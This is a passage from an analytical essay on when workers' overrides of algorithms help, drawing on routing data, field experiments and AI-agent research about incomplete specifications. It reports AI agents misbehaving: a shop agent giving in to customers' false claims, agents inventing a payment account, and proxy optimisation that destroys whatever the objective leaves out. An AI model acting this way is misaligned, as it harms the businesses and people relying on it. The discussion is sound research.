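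Rules about the codes account for about 84 per cent of the improvement from 0.0703 to 0.0199. That share depends on the order the rules are added in, because past routes also reveal much of the code order. Still, the program came close to the drivers' routes mainly by following a numbering system that Amazon invented.

An experiment by an Amazon Web Services team supports the same conclusion. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, trained a model on sequences of zone codes. The same code can refer to different places. For instance, A-1.2D was near longitude −118 on one route and −122 on another, which would fit Los Angeles and Seattle. Using separate models for different locations had little effect on the scores, so the team treated all zones with the same code as identical and still scored 0.0374. Knowing where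 to park in Los Angeles doesn't help in Seattle, so a pattern that works equally well in both is unlikely to be local knowledge.

The winners suspected that the large-scale patterns came from Amazon's algorithms and that drivers had made local adjustments. The way Amazon loads its vans may also contribute to these patterns. JPT Optimization's *Amazon Zone Sticker*, a page on the winning team's website, shows parcels in bags and a sticker with a zone code. If staff pack the bags by zone, a driver who empties one bag before opening the next will follow the zones without looking at the planned route.

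Drivers may still have added something. They may have kept to the zones because the zones worked well, and the people who drew the zones may have consulted drivers. The drivers' routes took 12.9 per cent longer than the fastest possible ones, or about 23 minutes on a three-hour drive. Drivers may have spent some of that extra time avoiding bad roads and finding somewhere to park, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of it the software had already planned. Cook and colleagues write that they would need the undisclosed planned routes to find out.

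The contest was also badly suited to finding the kind of knowledge Amazon wanted. Parking and gates matter at individual stops, but few stops or streets appeared more than once in the training data, and Amazon had altered the coordinates to protect customers' privacy. A driver who knows about a locked gate might also do no more than swap two neighbouring addresses, and the scoring formula gives little weight to such a swap because the travel time between them is short.

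An AI agent that learned to plan from the same records would learn Amazon's zone rules together with whatever the drivers knew, and it could not tell them apart either. If Amazon then redrew its zones, the agent might keep following the old ones as if they were the drivers' advice.

### Data that would separate knowledge from instructions

The first requirement is the planned order, which Amazon left out. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) includes it for a logistics company's routes in two countries, along with the order each driver followed. The dataset also identifies the drivers, so a researcher can check whether several drivers make the same change at the same address or only one does.

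A driver who departs from the planned order visibly disagrees with it, but a driver who keeps to it may have chosen the same order anyway. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) makes this point about travellers who receive route advice. The planner can tell whether a traveller followed the advice only when the recommended route differs from the one the traveller would otherwise have taken.

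A simplified calculation shows how this applies to zones. Suppose that the plan always has drivers finish a zone before they leave it, and that they do so 90 per cent of the time. Let c be the proportion of occasions on which drivers simply follow the plan, and k the probability that they finish the zone when they decide for themselves. Then

c + (1 − c)k = 0.9.

This equation holds if drivers follow the plan 90 per cent of the time and otherwise never finish a zone (c = 0.9, k = 0). It also holds if they ignore the plan and choose to finish zones 90 per cent of the time (c = 0, k = 0.9), or if they follow it half the time and otherwise finish zones 80 per cent of the time (c = 0.5, k = 0.8). Recording another million routes under the same plan would not show which of these is true.

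Suppose that on some days the planner tells drivers to leave a zone early, and they finish it only 40 per cent of the time. The drivers who finish it must be deciding for themselves, so (1 − c)k = 0.4. Subtracting this from the first equation gives c = 0.5, so k = 0.8. The company would have to choose those days at random, since drivers might behave differently on days that were already unusual.

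Even then, k measures what drivers do when they decide for themselves, which does not always reflect what they know. A driver who has followed Amazon's zones for three years may keep to them from habit. Redrawing the zones would help, because a driver who still follows the old boundaries cannot be obeying the current plan. To tell habit from knowledge, the company would also need the driver's reason and some record of what happened at the stop. For example, if a driver reports that a bay closes early, the company can compare the report with the times other drivers found it shut.

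### Routing research since the contest

Most later work has tried to predict drivers' behaviour more accurately, without separating its causes. Scroccaro and colleagues used inverse optimisation, which starts with the routes drivers took and looks for a cost for each leg that would give those routes the lowest total cost, or nearly so. The team learned costs for travel between zones and scored 0.0302, which would have won second place in 2021. They interpret the costs as drivers' preferences, but if a driver followed the planned route, the method instead recovers the costs the planning software used.

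*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to learn explicit rules as well as costs. On Amazon's data, its score improved from 0.0633 with distances alone to 0.0533 with rules and learned costs. That is well behind the contest's winners, but the aim was a model that people can read. The rules it selected group zones whose codes share certain letters and numbers. Holani and colleagues treat this as a regularity in drivers' behaviour, although Amazon devised the codes. Because the rules are readable, a depot manager could recognise the company's own sorting scheme in them, whereas a neural network that had learned the same thing would be harder to check.

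A company can predict route deviations and estimate arrival times without knowing why drivers leave the planned route, but it needs their reasons to correct its map. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025) used more than 20,000 past routes and predicted deviations 19 per cent more accurately than earlier methods. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) covers ride-hailing drivers, who may leave the recommended route because of personal preference or tacit knowledge of the roads. It predicts a range of routes a driver might take, so that the company can assign passengers with less risk of a late arrival.

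A more direct approach is to ask the drivers. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) drew on a survey of twenty delivery riders in and around Bengaluru. It turned some of the problems they described into four questions about whether each leg of a planned route crosses water, a railway line, a pedestrian area, or a park or forest. A language model then answers the questions for each leg. Because the questions come from riders' accounts, they are less likely to repeat a pattern that the planning software had created. But they are general questions that a good map could often answer. Planners would have to ask the riders again about each street to learn details such as a gate that a guard locks at ten.

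## When workers who override a system are right

An override is a worker's decision not to follow a system's recommendation or instruction. Delivery drivers often override their planned routes, but route records alone don't show whether a driver acted on local knowledge, out of habit, or by mistake. Studies of other jobs offer better evidence because several employers have let people overrule a system in some cases but not others, and compared the results. The results differ widely, and a small model helps explain why.

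### A simple model

Suppose a system predicts how many minutes a lorry will take to unload. The actual time is

y = s + l + n.

Here s is the system's prediction, l is the worker's private information, and n is noise that nobody can predict. Private information means a relevant local factor that the worker knows and the system does not, such as the state of the gate. Both l and n average zero, and they are independent of each other.

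The worker starts from the system's figure and adds her own estimate of the local factor. Her estimate has a constant bias b and a random error e, so she predicts s + l + b + e. Writing σ² for a variance, the average squared errors are:

- System: σ_l² + σ_n²
- Worker: b² + σ_e² + σ_n²

The noise affects both equally, so the worker is more accurate when

σ_l² > b² + σ_e².

If the local factor has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, the system's squared error, excluding noise, is 64. A worker with a bias of 5 minutes and a random error of 4 does better, at 25 + 16 = 41. With a bias of 7 she does worse, at 49 + 16 = 65, although she knows just as much about the site.

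Her estimate is still useful in that case. If the company has noticed that she is always 7 minutes too high, it can subtract 7, which leaves an error of 16. So a company that rejects a biased worker's overrides may be discarding good information.

A worker can also do better by stepping in less often. Suppose heavy rain falls one night in ten and adds 20 minutes at the gate the next day. A system that uses only the average adds 2 minutes every day, so its average squared error is 36 (0.1 × 18² + 0.9 × 2²). A worker who adjusts every prediction, with a bias of 5 minutes and a random error of 4 minutes, has a higher error of 41 (5² + 4²). If she adjusts only after heavy rain, the average squared error falls to 7.7 (0.1 × 41 + 0.9 × 2²).

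### Packers who took a larger box

Workers can deviate from an instruction without claiming to know better. In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers deviated from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by using a larger box. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two causes. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, illustrates the second kind with an order that has many items or unusual shapes.

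The researchers then changed the software to predict when packers would switch to a larger box and prescribe the larger box from the start. For two weeks in 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version, in a trial with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Van Mieghem and colleagues report that, on the packages the new version targeted, departures fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Larger boxes can cost more, but Miller reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard.

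The new version didn't require an explanation of why a packer would change the box, and the trial doesn't show how often packers had the better solution. It does suggest that the old software had the wrong objective, because it was designed to fill boxes tightly without accounting for how hard a tight box is to pack. Packing difficulty is a fact about the site, just as shelf size is, even if no single packer could have predicted packing times better than the software.

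### Merchants who heard about new car parts

A car-parts retailer had a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The tool used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. Merchants, the head-office buyers who choose the stock, rejected more than half of its recommendations. In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

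*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall but raised it for products new to the market, by more than 23 per cent according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Owners get parts from the dealer while a car is under warranty, so the retailer has few sales of a new part to learn from. The part's manufacturer already knows how often dealers order it, and merchants regularly talk to manufacturers.

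In the model, the variance of the local factor, σ_l², is large for a new part. After a few years, the retailer's own sales figures contain most of what a supplier could say about demand, so σ_l² is small and the merchant's errors outweigh it. The overall result was a loss because most of the parts were mature or in decline.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. Merchants adjusted the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm still calculated the stock levels. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that this raised profit by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving the forecast alone. One plausible reason for the difference is that correcting a forecast adds information to the calculation, while vetoing a removal replaces the calculation. But the experiments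 used different tools, so comparing them can't establish this.

The study's *Web Appendix* gives a condition close to the one above. Let V be the variance of the merchants' changes and C the covariance between those changes and the algorithm's errors, where an error is positive if the forecast is too high. The changes make the forecast less noisy only if C < −V/2. In the model, C equals −σ_l² and V equals σ_l² + σ_e², so the condition becomes σ_l² > σ_e². The measured values were V = 2,361 and C = −2,065. If the model holds, the part of demand that only the merchants could see had a variance of about 2,065, compared with about 296 for their random errors. Their average change to the forecast was only 0.32, so they added information about particular products rather than correcting an overall bias in the forecast.

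The merchants improved forecasts mainly for new products, where they cut the average squared error, measured relative to the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, they changed about four in five forecasts, but the error fell only from 2.26 to 2.25. Almost all of the extra profit came from the most profitable fifth of products, and the merchants' changes reduced profit on some of the less profitable ones. A company could therefore ask merchants to review far fewer forecasts and lose little profit.

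### One discount for every country

Knowledge of one place can do harm when it is applied to many places. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets each product's discount separately for each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can override it with a larger discount. They may have noticed a trend that the sales data don't yet show, but their discount applies in every country where Zalando sells the product.

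Suppose a trend changes the right price by 8 euros in one of twelve countries and has no effect in the other eleven. A manager who knows the exact change but applies it in all twelve countries removes a squared error of 64 in one and adds 64 in each of the others.

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested the managers' overrides in two field experiments. Before each experiment, they ranked the overrides by how much Zalando's forecasts predicted the profit margin would differ between the manager's price and the algorithm's.

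The pilot covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries and included only the half of overrides that were predicted to do worst. For 15 days the company blocked a random selection of these overrides without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30 per cent and reduced revenue by 60 per cent, but increased profit by 237 per cent. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because these products made very little profit at the managers' prices. Prices also varied more between countries when the company blocked the overrides, as one would expect if uniform discounts were part of the problem.

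The larger experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked good and bad overrides alike. On average, revenue fell by 38 per cent on products that managers had tried to reprice, and profit did not clearly change. But blocking the half of the overrides with the better predictions reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping.

Zalando could therefore use forecasts it already had to sort useful overrides from harmful ones in advance. But the forecasts probably undervalue some of the managers' best decisions because they lack trends the managers have spotted, and a company that blocked every override with a poor prediction would lose those decisions. The experiments also lasted only two weeks, and a discount that clears winter coats before spring may pay off only later.

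### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

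Comparing the judges with the algorithm is hard because nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have missed a court date if released. But the way the court assigned judges to shifts meant that defendants got a judge almost at random. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who was merely stricter did not count as less accurate.

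When they overrode the algorithm, 10 per cent of the judges did better than it and 90 per cent did worse. Sixty-nine per cent of the judges did worse than releasing the same number of people at random would have. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

The better judges were hard to recognise from outside. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Experience, gender and political party made no clear difference, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. What differed was how the judges used information that the algorithm ignored:

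- In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.
- The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, neither of which is a strong sign of risk.
- Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting another trial. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges released fewer defendants in unrelated cases, by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' release rates hardly changed.

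The weaker judges' reaction to a violent case counts as random error in the model, since it depends on what the judge happened to hear that week. Judges' results in the first half of their cases also predicted their results in the second half, so a court could in principle find out whose overrides to trust. But estimates for individual judges are imprecise, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, calls the evidence on private information suggestive because the sample of judges is small.

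These judges also had little local knowledge. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Their private information was mostly a few lines of the report that the algorithm didn't use. A packer who has stood at the same gate for a year has much more local knowledge, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often packers are wrong.

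### Managers who knew their staff

Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency had always decided which legal analysts prepared which cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. In 2023, the agency tested removing human judgement from these assignments. An algorithm assigned cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts, while managers continued to assign them to 39 others. The algorithm took account of deadlines, expected working time and complexity, and spread the work evenly.

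Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 1,405 cases to the end of the year. Analysts finished 44.1 per cent of cases on time when managers assigned them and 37.8 per cent when the algorithm did. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, the researchers estimated that the algorithm lowered the on-time rate by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.07). This is moderate evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in fourteen. The researchers found no sign in fines or appeals that the quality of the work changed.

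Managers appear to have done better because they gave complex cases to people who could handle them. Under the managers, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. Most of the loss seemed to come from complex cases, though that result was only weakly significant and did not appear in another version of the analysis.

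The agency's files record years of experience, so an algorithm could use them. But the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when the algorithm was drawing up their lists. Managers could also learn from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which no file recorded. The experiment may slightly overstate how well managers do, because they had fewer analysts than usual to consider.

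The agency also showed suggested completion dates on randomly chosen cases. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly when managers had assigned the cases. The algorithm was more useful for scheduling work than for deciding who should do it.

### Comparing the settings

The table compares the settings by what people could see, when they could learn whether they had been right, and whose interests their decisions served. Some entries are inferences from how the work is organised.

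| Who decided | What they could see | When the result was known | Whose interests it served | Effect of their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba packers | The items and the box | Within minutes | The company's and the packer's own | Departures slowed packing, but planning for them saved time |
| Merchants vetoing removals | News from suppliers | After months, because parts sell slowly | The retailer's | Profitability down 5.77%, but up for new products |
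| Merchants changing forecasts | Probably similar news | After months | The retailer's | Profit up 4.92% |
| Zalando category managers | Fashion trends | Sales within days, but not what the algorithm's price would have earned | The company's | No clear change in profit overall |
| Bail judges | A written report | After months, and never for people they detained | The public's, and perhaps the judge's own | Missed court dates and new arrests up 2.4 points |
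| Managers in Peru | Their analysts' daily work | After weeks or months | The agency's, with some room for favouritism | About 5 points more cases finished on time |

Fast feedback should reduce a worker's bias, since somebody who sees each mistake can correct for it. The table supports this only weakly. Bail judges had the worst feedback and did badly, but merchants also waited months for results and still did well with new parts. The information a person could see seems to have mattered more than the speed of feedback.

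Conflicting interests act like a bias in the model, because they push every decision in the same direction. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes another car-parts retailer's stocking tool, which managers overrode in 48 per cent of decisions. They were probably wrong to do so in 38 per cent of all decisions, or about four in five overrides. When managers overrode the tool for company-owned stores, they reduced the recommended stock 7 per cent of the time. For stores with independent owners, who wanted to keep cash, they reduced it 37 per cent of the time, and often refused parts that would probably have sold. The managers may have had the same information in both cases, but the owners' wishes changed how they used it.

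People may also follow a system to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A worker who expects to be blamed only for departing from the system has a reason to stay silent even when she knows the plan will fail.

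### When local knowledge is worth more than its errors

Taken together, the model and the experiments suggest that a worker's override is likely to help under these conditions:

1. The local factor is large and the system's data don't yet contain it, as with a car part that has no sales history. This advantage shrinks as data accumulate, so a rule that lets merchants overrule the system on new products should lapse as the products age.
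2. The worker steps in because of something particular, such as last night's rain. A low rate of overrides is not enough, since good and bad judges overrode equally often.
3. The decision reaches no further than the knowledge. A Zalando manager who spots a trend in Sweden should be able to change the Swedish price alone.
4. The worker wants the same result as the organisation, or the organisation can measure the difference and correct for it.
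5. The stakes justify the worker's time. The model counts every minute of error equally, but merchants gained nearly all their extra profit on a fifth of the products.

Strength in one of these conditions can make up for weakness in another. A driver who dislikes long walks may exaggerate how bad the parking is, but if the only parking space is closed, she is still right to override the system.

### What carries over to AI agents

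The inequality applies to any system that makes predictions, including a general-purpose agent, but the percentages from these experiments do not carry over to such an agent. Nearly all of the systems were narrow algorithms built for one task with data from the place where they were used. The city had developed and tested its bail algorithm on its own defendants, and Zalando's forecasts used its own sales. The systems' predictions therefore already reflected much of the local context. A general-purpose agent newly deployed in a café has no such data from the café, so σ_l² is larger and the staff have more to add.

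An agent can close part of that gap because it can read ordinary text. Some of the bail judges' private information was a written note about mental illness, which a language model could take into account. A merchant's conversation with a supplier would still be private until the merchant told somebody.

Agents also make errors unrelated to missing local facts, such as inventing a payment account. Suppose an agent adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, which raises its squared error from 64 to 73. The worker with a bias of 7, whose squared error is 65, was slightly less accurate than the system before. She is now more accurate if she notices the agent's error and corrects it. If she starts from the agent's figure without noticing the error, her squared error rises to 74, and she is less accurate by the same margin as before.

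Another difference is who decides whether a worker's override takes effect. In the pricing and merchant experiments, the company decided in advance. An agent may have to decide during a conversation, and the one that ran Anthropic's snack shop gave in to customers whose claims were false. A company that wants an agent to accept good overrides also has to specify whom the agent should believe, and on which subjects.

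There is less field evidence on agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled some standard requests, and people could step in. Service became faster, and its quality did not change materially. The experiment measured the effect of adding the agent to a team of people, not whether the people were right when they stepped in.

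Many of the facts that agents miss are also unlike the predictions in these studies. A judge who says that a defendant will come back to court is making a forecast, and forecasts are especially prone to bias and random error. A barista who says that the kitchen has no stove is reporting something she can see, so both errors are close to zero. Her report can still be out of date, but someone can go and look. If a packer says that a lorry will need 70 minutes and the agent estimates 62, one delivery is little evidence of who is more accurate, so the company has to compare many of her estimates with the times the lorries took.

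## How an agent acts on instructions that omit a local constraint

Workers can override a plan only after the agent has made one. The agent bases its plan on a specification, which is everything that defines what it should achieve and avoid, including instructions, objectives, rules and examples. In the warehouse with two loading bays, the specification was roughly to use the free bay nearest to the goods' destination. It left out the fact that the gate of bay 2 sticks after heavy rain.

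### Why no specification is complete

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can't normally write one, and that the objectives they give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, even though the agreement lists no exceptions.

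Several of their reasons apply to the loading bay:

- The writer doesn't think of every situation. A shift lead who writes the instructions in a dry June may not think of rain.
- Working out all the cases costs too much. A site with only twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it rained or whether the forklift is charged, has more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Most of them make no difference, but somebody would have to find out which do.
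- Some conditions are hard to describe or check, such as how much rain counts as heavy.
- People sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.
- Someone who knows about a gap may keep quiet because the knowledge is worth more to them while it stays private.

Employees cope with incomplete contracts every day. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She works out an implied term from law, custom and the likely consequences, such as having to pay for the vase, losing her job or feeling ashamed.

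Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could build the right norms into a machine in advance, because the right action depends on the setting. Suppose a robot carrying boxes finds a vase in its path. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system needs a way to consult the norms around it, as a human employee does.

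A new packer could not learn from any law or custom that the gate sticks. She would learn it from a colleague, from the puddle in the track, or by asking. An agent has to infer it from general knowledge or evidence at the site, or ask staff.

Instructions can also omit a constraint that nobody working at a single desk can see. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company where five AI agents deal with the same customer in turn, and each may grant compensation up to its own limit. The total can exceed the company's cap even when every payment is within its limit. Failures of this general kind recurred in their experiments. A human clerk with perfect knowledge of one desk could make the same mistake.

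### What optimisation does to whatever the objective omits

Companies often give an agent a proxy objective, a measurable goal used in place of everything they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens to the things such a goal leaves out. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about L features of the world and wants more of each.
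- The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The machine's objective covers only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of those.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The machine keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

They prove that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted feature is above that level, the machine can lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in its objective, and score higher, so the process has not yet settled.

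The original example is a video site with four features, but a version with two shows the same effect. Suppose a warehouse manager values loading speed (a) and the condition of the gates (g) equally, so the total value is a + g. Keeping either at a given level takes weekly staff hours equal to the square of that level, and the staff have 100 hours a week, so a² + g² can't exceed 100. The agent's instructions mention only loading speed.

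| Loading speed (a) | Condition of the gates (g) | Value to the manager (a + g) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent's score goes up in every row. At first the manager gains slightly too, because the gates were getting too many of the hours. By the last row nobody maintains the gates, and the manager is worse off than at the start. A short trial might cover only the change from the first row to the second, and the company would conclude that the agent works.

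The loss in this example stops at 4 because the condition of the gates can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss is unlimited. Roughly, this happens when a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person, and an omitted feature can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further gain in speed is worth less relative to the losses it causes in everything else.

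The same paper analyses two remedies. One is to make the agent leave every unmentioned feature as it is. If the warehouse starts at a = 5 and g = 8, it uses 89 hours, and the agent can spend the other 11 raising speed to 6 without touching the gates. But this requires the agent to recognise features that nobody has mentioned. The other remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals, which in the example means telling the agent to stop just after a = 7. This works only if the agent changes things slowly relative to how often the person checks, and doesn't waste resources along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the remedies can, under further assumptions, lead to the best possible state.

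### Where a language model breaks the assumptions

A language model's training gives it a general tendency to avoid injuring people, blocking fire exits or wrecking machinery, so these things have some weight in its plans even if the instructions leave them out. An agent also usually stops when it has an acceptable plan for the day, without pushing loading speed to its limit. It is more likely to push for maximum speed if a company has it pursue a numerical target for months, or trains it on its score.

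The omission of the gate also differs from those in the theorem, because the agent didn't know the bay was unusable and wasn't sacrificing the gate for speed.

An agent that searches for spare capacity may run into local constraints more often than one that chooses at random, because people may be avoiding what the system shows as free. Staff keep lorries away from bay 2 after rain, so the booking system shows it as free more often than bay 1, and an agent looking for free bays will tend to pick it. The same could happen with a meeting room that nobody books because its heating is broken.

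General knowledge can prevent some of these errors, but it is unreliable even when no local fact is missing. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) takes its title from a question about getting to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. A model that always chose to drive would get this right without considering the constraint, so the test pairs each question with a version that lacks the constraint and checks whether the answer changes. Constraints about what must be present, like the car, were the hardest kind for 12 of 14 models. Only one of the twelve planned comparisons of different prompts showed an improvement.

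The agent in the Stockholm café ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove. No one had told it about the kitchen, whereas a model that overlooks the car has at least been told about a car wash.

### Evidence in the way people left the site

People who have worked somewhere for years have usually arranged it to suit themselves. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) realised that a robot could use this arrangement as evidence of their preferences. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is still intact although she has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), about a follow-up to this work, gives the example of a house of cards, which somebody must have cared enough to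 build because it can't form on its own.

Their method works backwards from the present state s₀. Let θ stand for one possible set of preferences that Alice might have. The program considers all the pasts that could have led to s₀ and adds up how likely each one would be if Alice had those preferences:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

It then looks for the preferences θ that make the present state most likely, and combines them with Alice's instruction. If she didn't care about the vase, many of her possible routes would have broken it, so an intact vase would be less likely.

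Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided the vase. It also inferred from apples already in a basket that it should pick more, though nobody had set that task. In another room, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and gave it the remaining battery. Simpler methods that penalise any change treated using up the battery as damage, and they let the train stop when the instruction didn't include keeping it running.

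The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase was intact only because she had never gone near it, so the robot learned nothing from its condition and broke it. The same could happen in a warehouse where a weak patch of floor lies off every usual route. The patch's good condition is no evidence that a forklift can cross it. The robot did avoid the vase when the program was unsure where Alice had started, because some of the possible routes it then considered for her passed the vase.

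Shah and colleagues gave the program a full description of how each room worked, which no real site provides. But an agent could use the same reasoning informally. If pallets block the door next to a fire door but never the fire door itself, staff probably keep it clear deliberately. Past bay assignments also show where people sent lorries in the rain. Like workers' memories, this evidence can be out of date. It also stops accumulating once the agent takes over, because new records show the agent's choices instead of the staff's, so a company should keep the older assignments, with their dates.

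Agents don't always look for evidence of this kind. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 tasks in simulated settings. Each request looked simple but depended on an unstated requirement that the agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3 per cent of the tasks. Models newer than this February 2026 study may do better, but its tasks were easier than the warehouse case in one respect, because the evidence was always available.

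### When a question is worth its cost

If the site doesn't reveal the constraint, the agent can ask somebody. Let p be the chance that a hidden constraint will spoil the plan, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of a question, including the worker's time and any delay. If the answer would reliably prevent the loss, asking pays when

pL > c.

If a mistake would lose 600 euros and asking costs 30, the agent should ask whenever p, the chance of that mistake, is above 5 per cent. An agent that estimates the chance at 2 per cent expects to lose 12 euros by going ahead, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 30 per cent, going ahead loses 180 euros on average, 150 more than asking would have cost.

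The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its estimate is wrong because it doesn't know that the constraint exists. The 2 per cent may be accurate for warehouses in general. Suppose one warehouse in fifteen has a gate that sticks on 30 per cent of wet mornings, and the others have no such problem. The average chance is then 2 per cent, which isn't the chance at any individual warehouse.

An agent can save money by asking about the site once, before the work starts, rather than separately for each lorry. Over 100 wet-morning deliveries to bay 2, a warehouse with the bad gate would lose 18,000 euros. One warehouse in fifteen has such a gate, so an agent that doesn't know whether its site has one faces an expected loss of 1,200 euros, while a single question costs 30. The saving depends on the agent keeping the answer, for example in a site memory, and on it thinking to ask in the first place.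 General knowledge about gates, drains and keys can help it think of the question.

An agent can also use past assignments to judge when a question is worthwhile. Suppose bay 2 is empty on half of all wet mornings in an ordinary warehouse, and on 95 per cent of them in a warehouse where staff avoid it. Each wet morning with the bay recorded as empty multiplies the odds of a bad gate by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After two such mornings, the chance of a bad gate has risen from 1 in 15 to about 20 per cent, so the chance that a delivery fails is about 6 per cent, just enough to justify a question. After six mornings the chance of failure is about 23 per cent. The bay might be empty for some harmless reason, but the agent doesn't need to be sure the gate is bad before asking.

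Asking about everything is wasteful. If the true chance of a loss is 2 per cent, questions about 100 deliveries would cost 3,000 euros and prevent losses of 1,200 euros. The answers may also get worse, because a packer who gets the same question forty times a week will probably stop thinking about it. If only half of her answers would prevent the loss, the chance of a loss has to exceed 10 per cent for a question to save more than it costs.

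### Whether agents notice what is missing

Researchers usually test this by removing information from a complete task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of office, software and tool-using tasks by removing goals, constraints, data sources or background. They then ran agents with and without a simulated user who could supply what was missing. The table gives results for some models on two of the three groups of tasks. Success means the agent completed the task in at least one of three attempts.

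| Model | Tool-using tasks: share of attempts with a question | Success without and with a user | Software repairs: share of attempts with a question | Success without and with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% and 74% | 81% | 69% and 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% and 71% | 11% | 79% and 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% and 65% | 0% | 73% and 72% |

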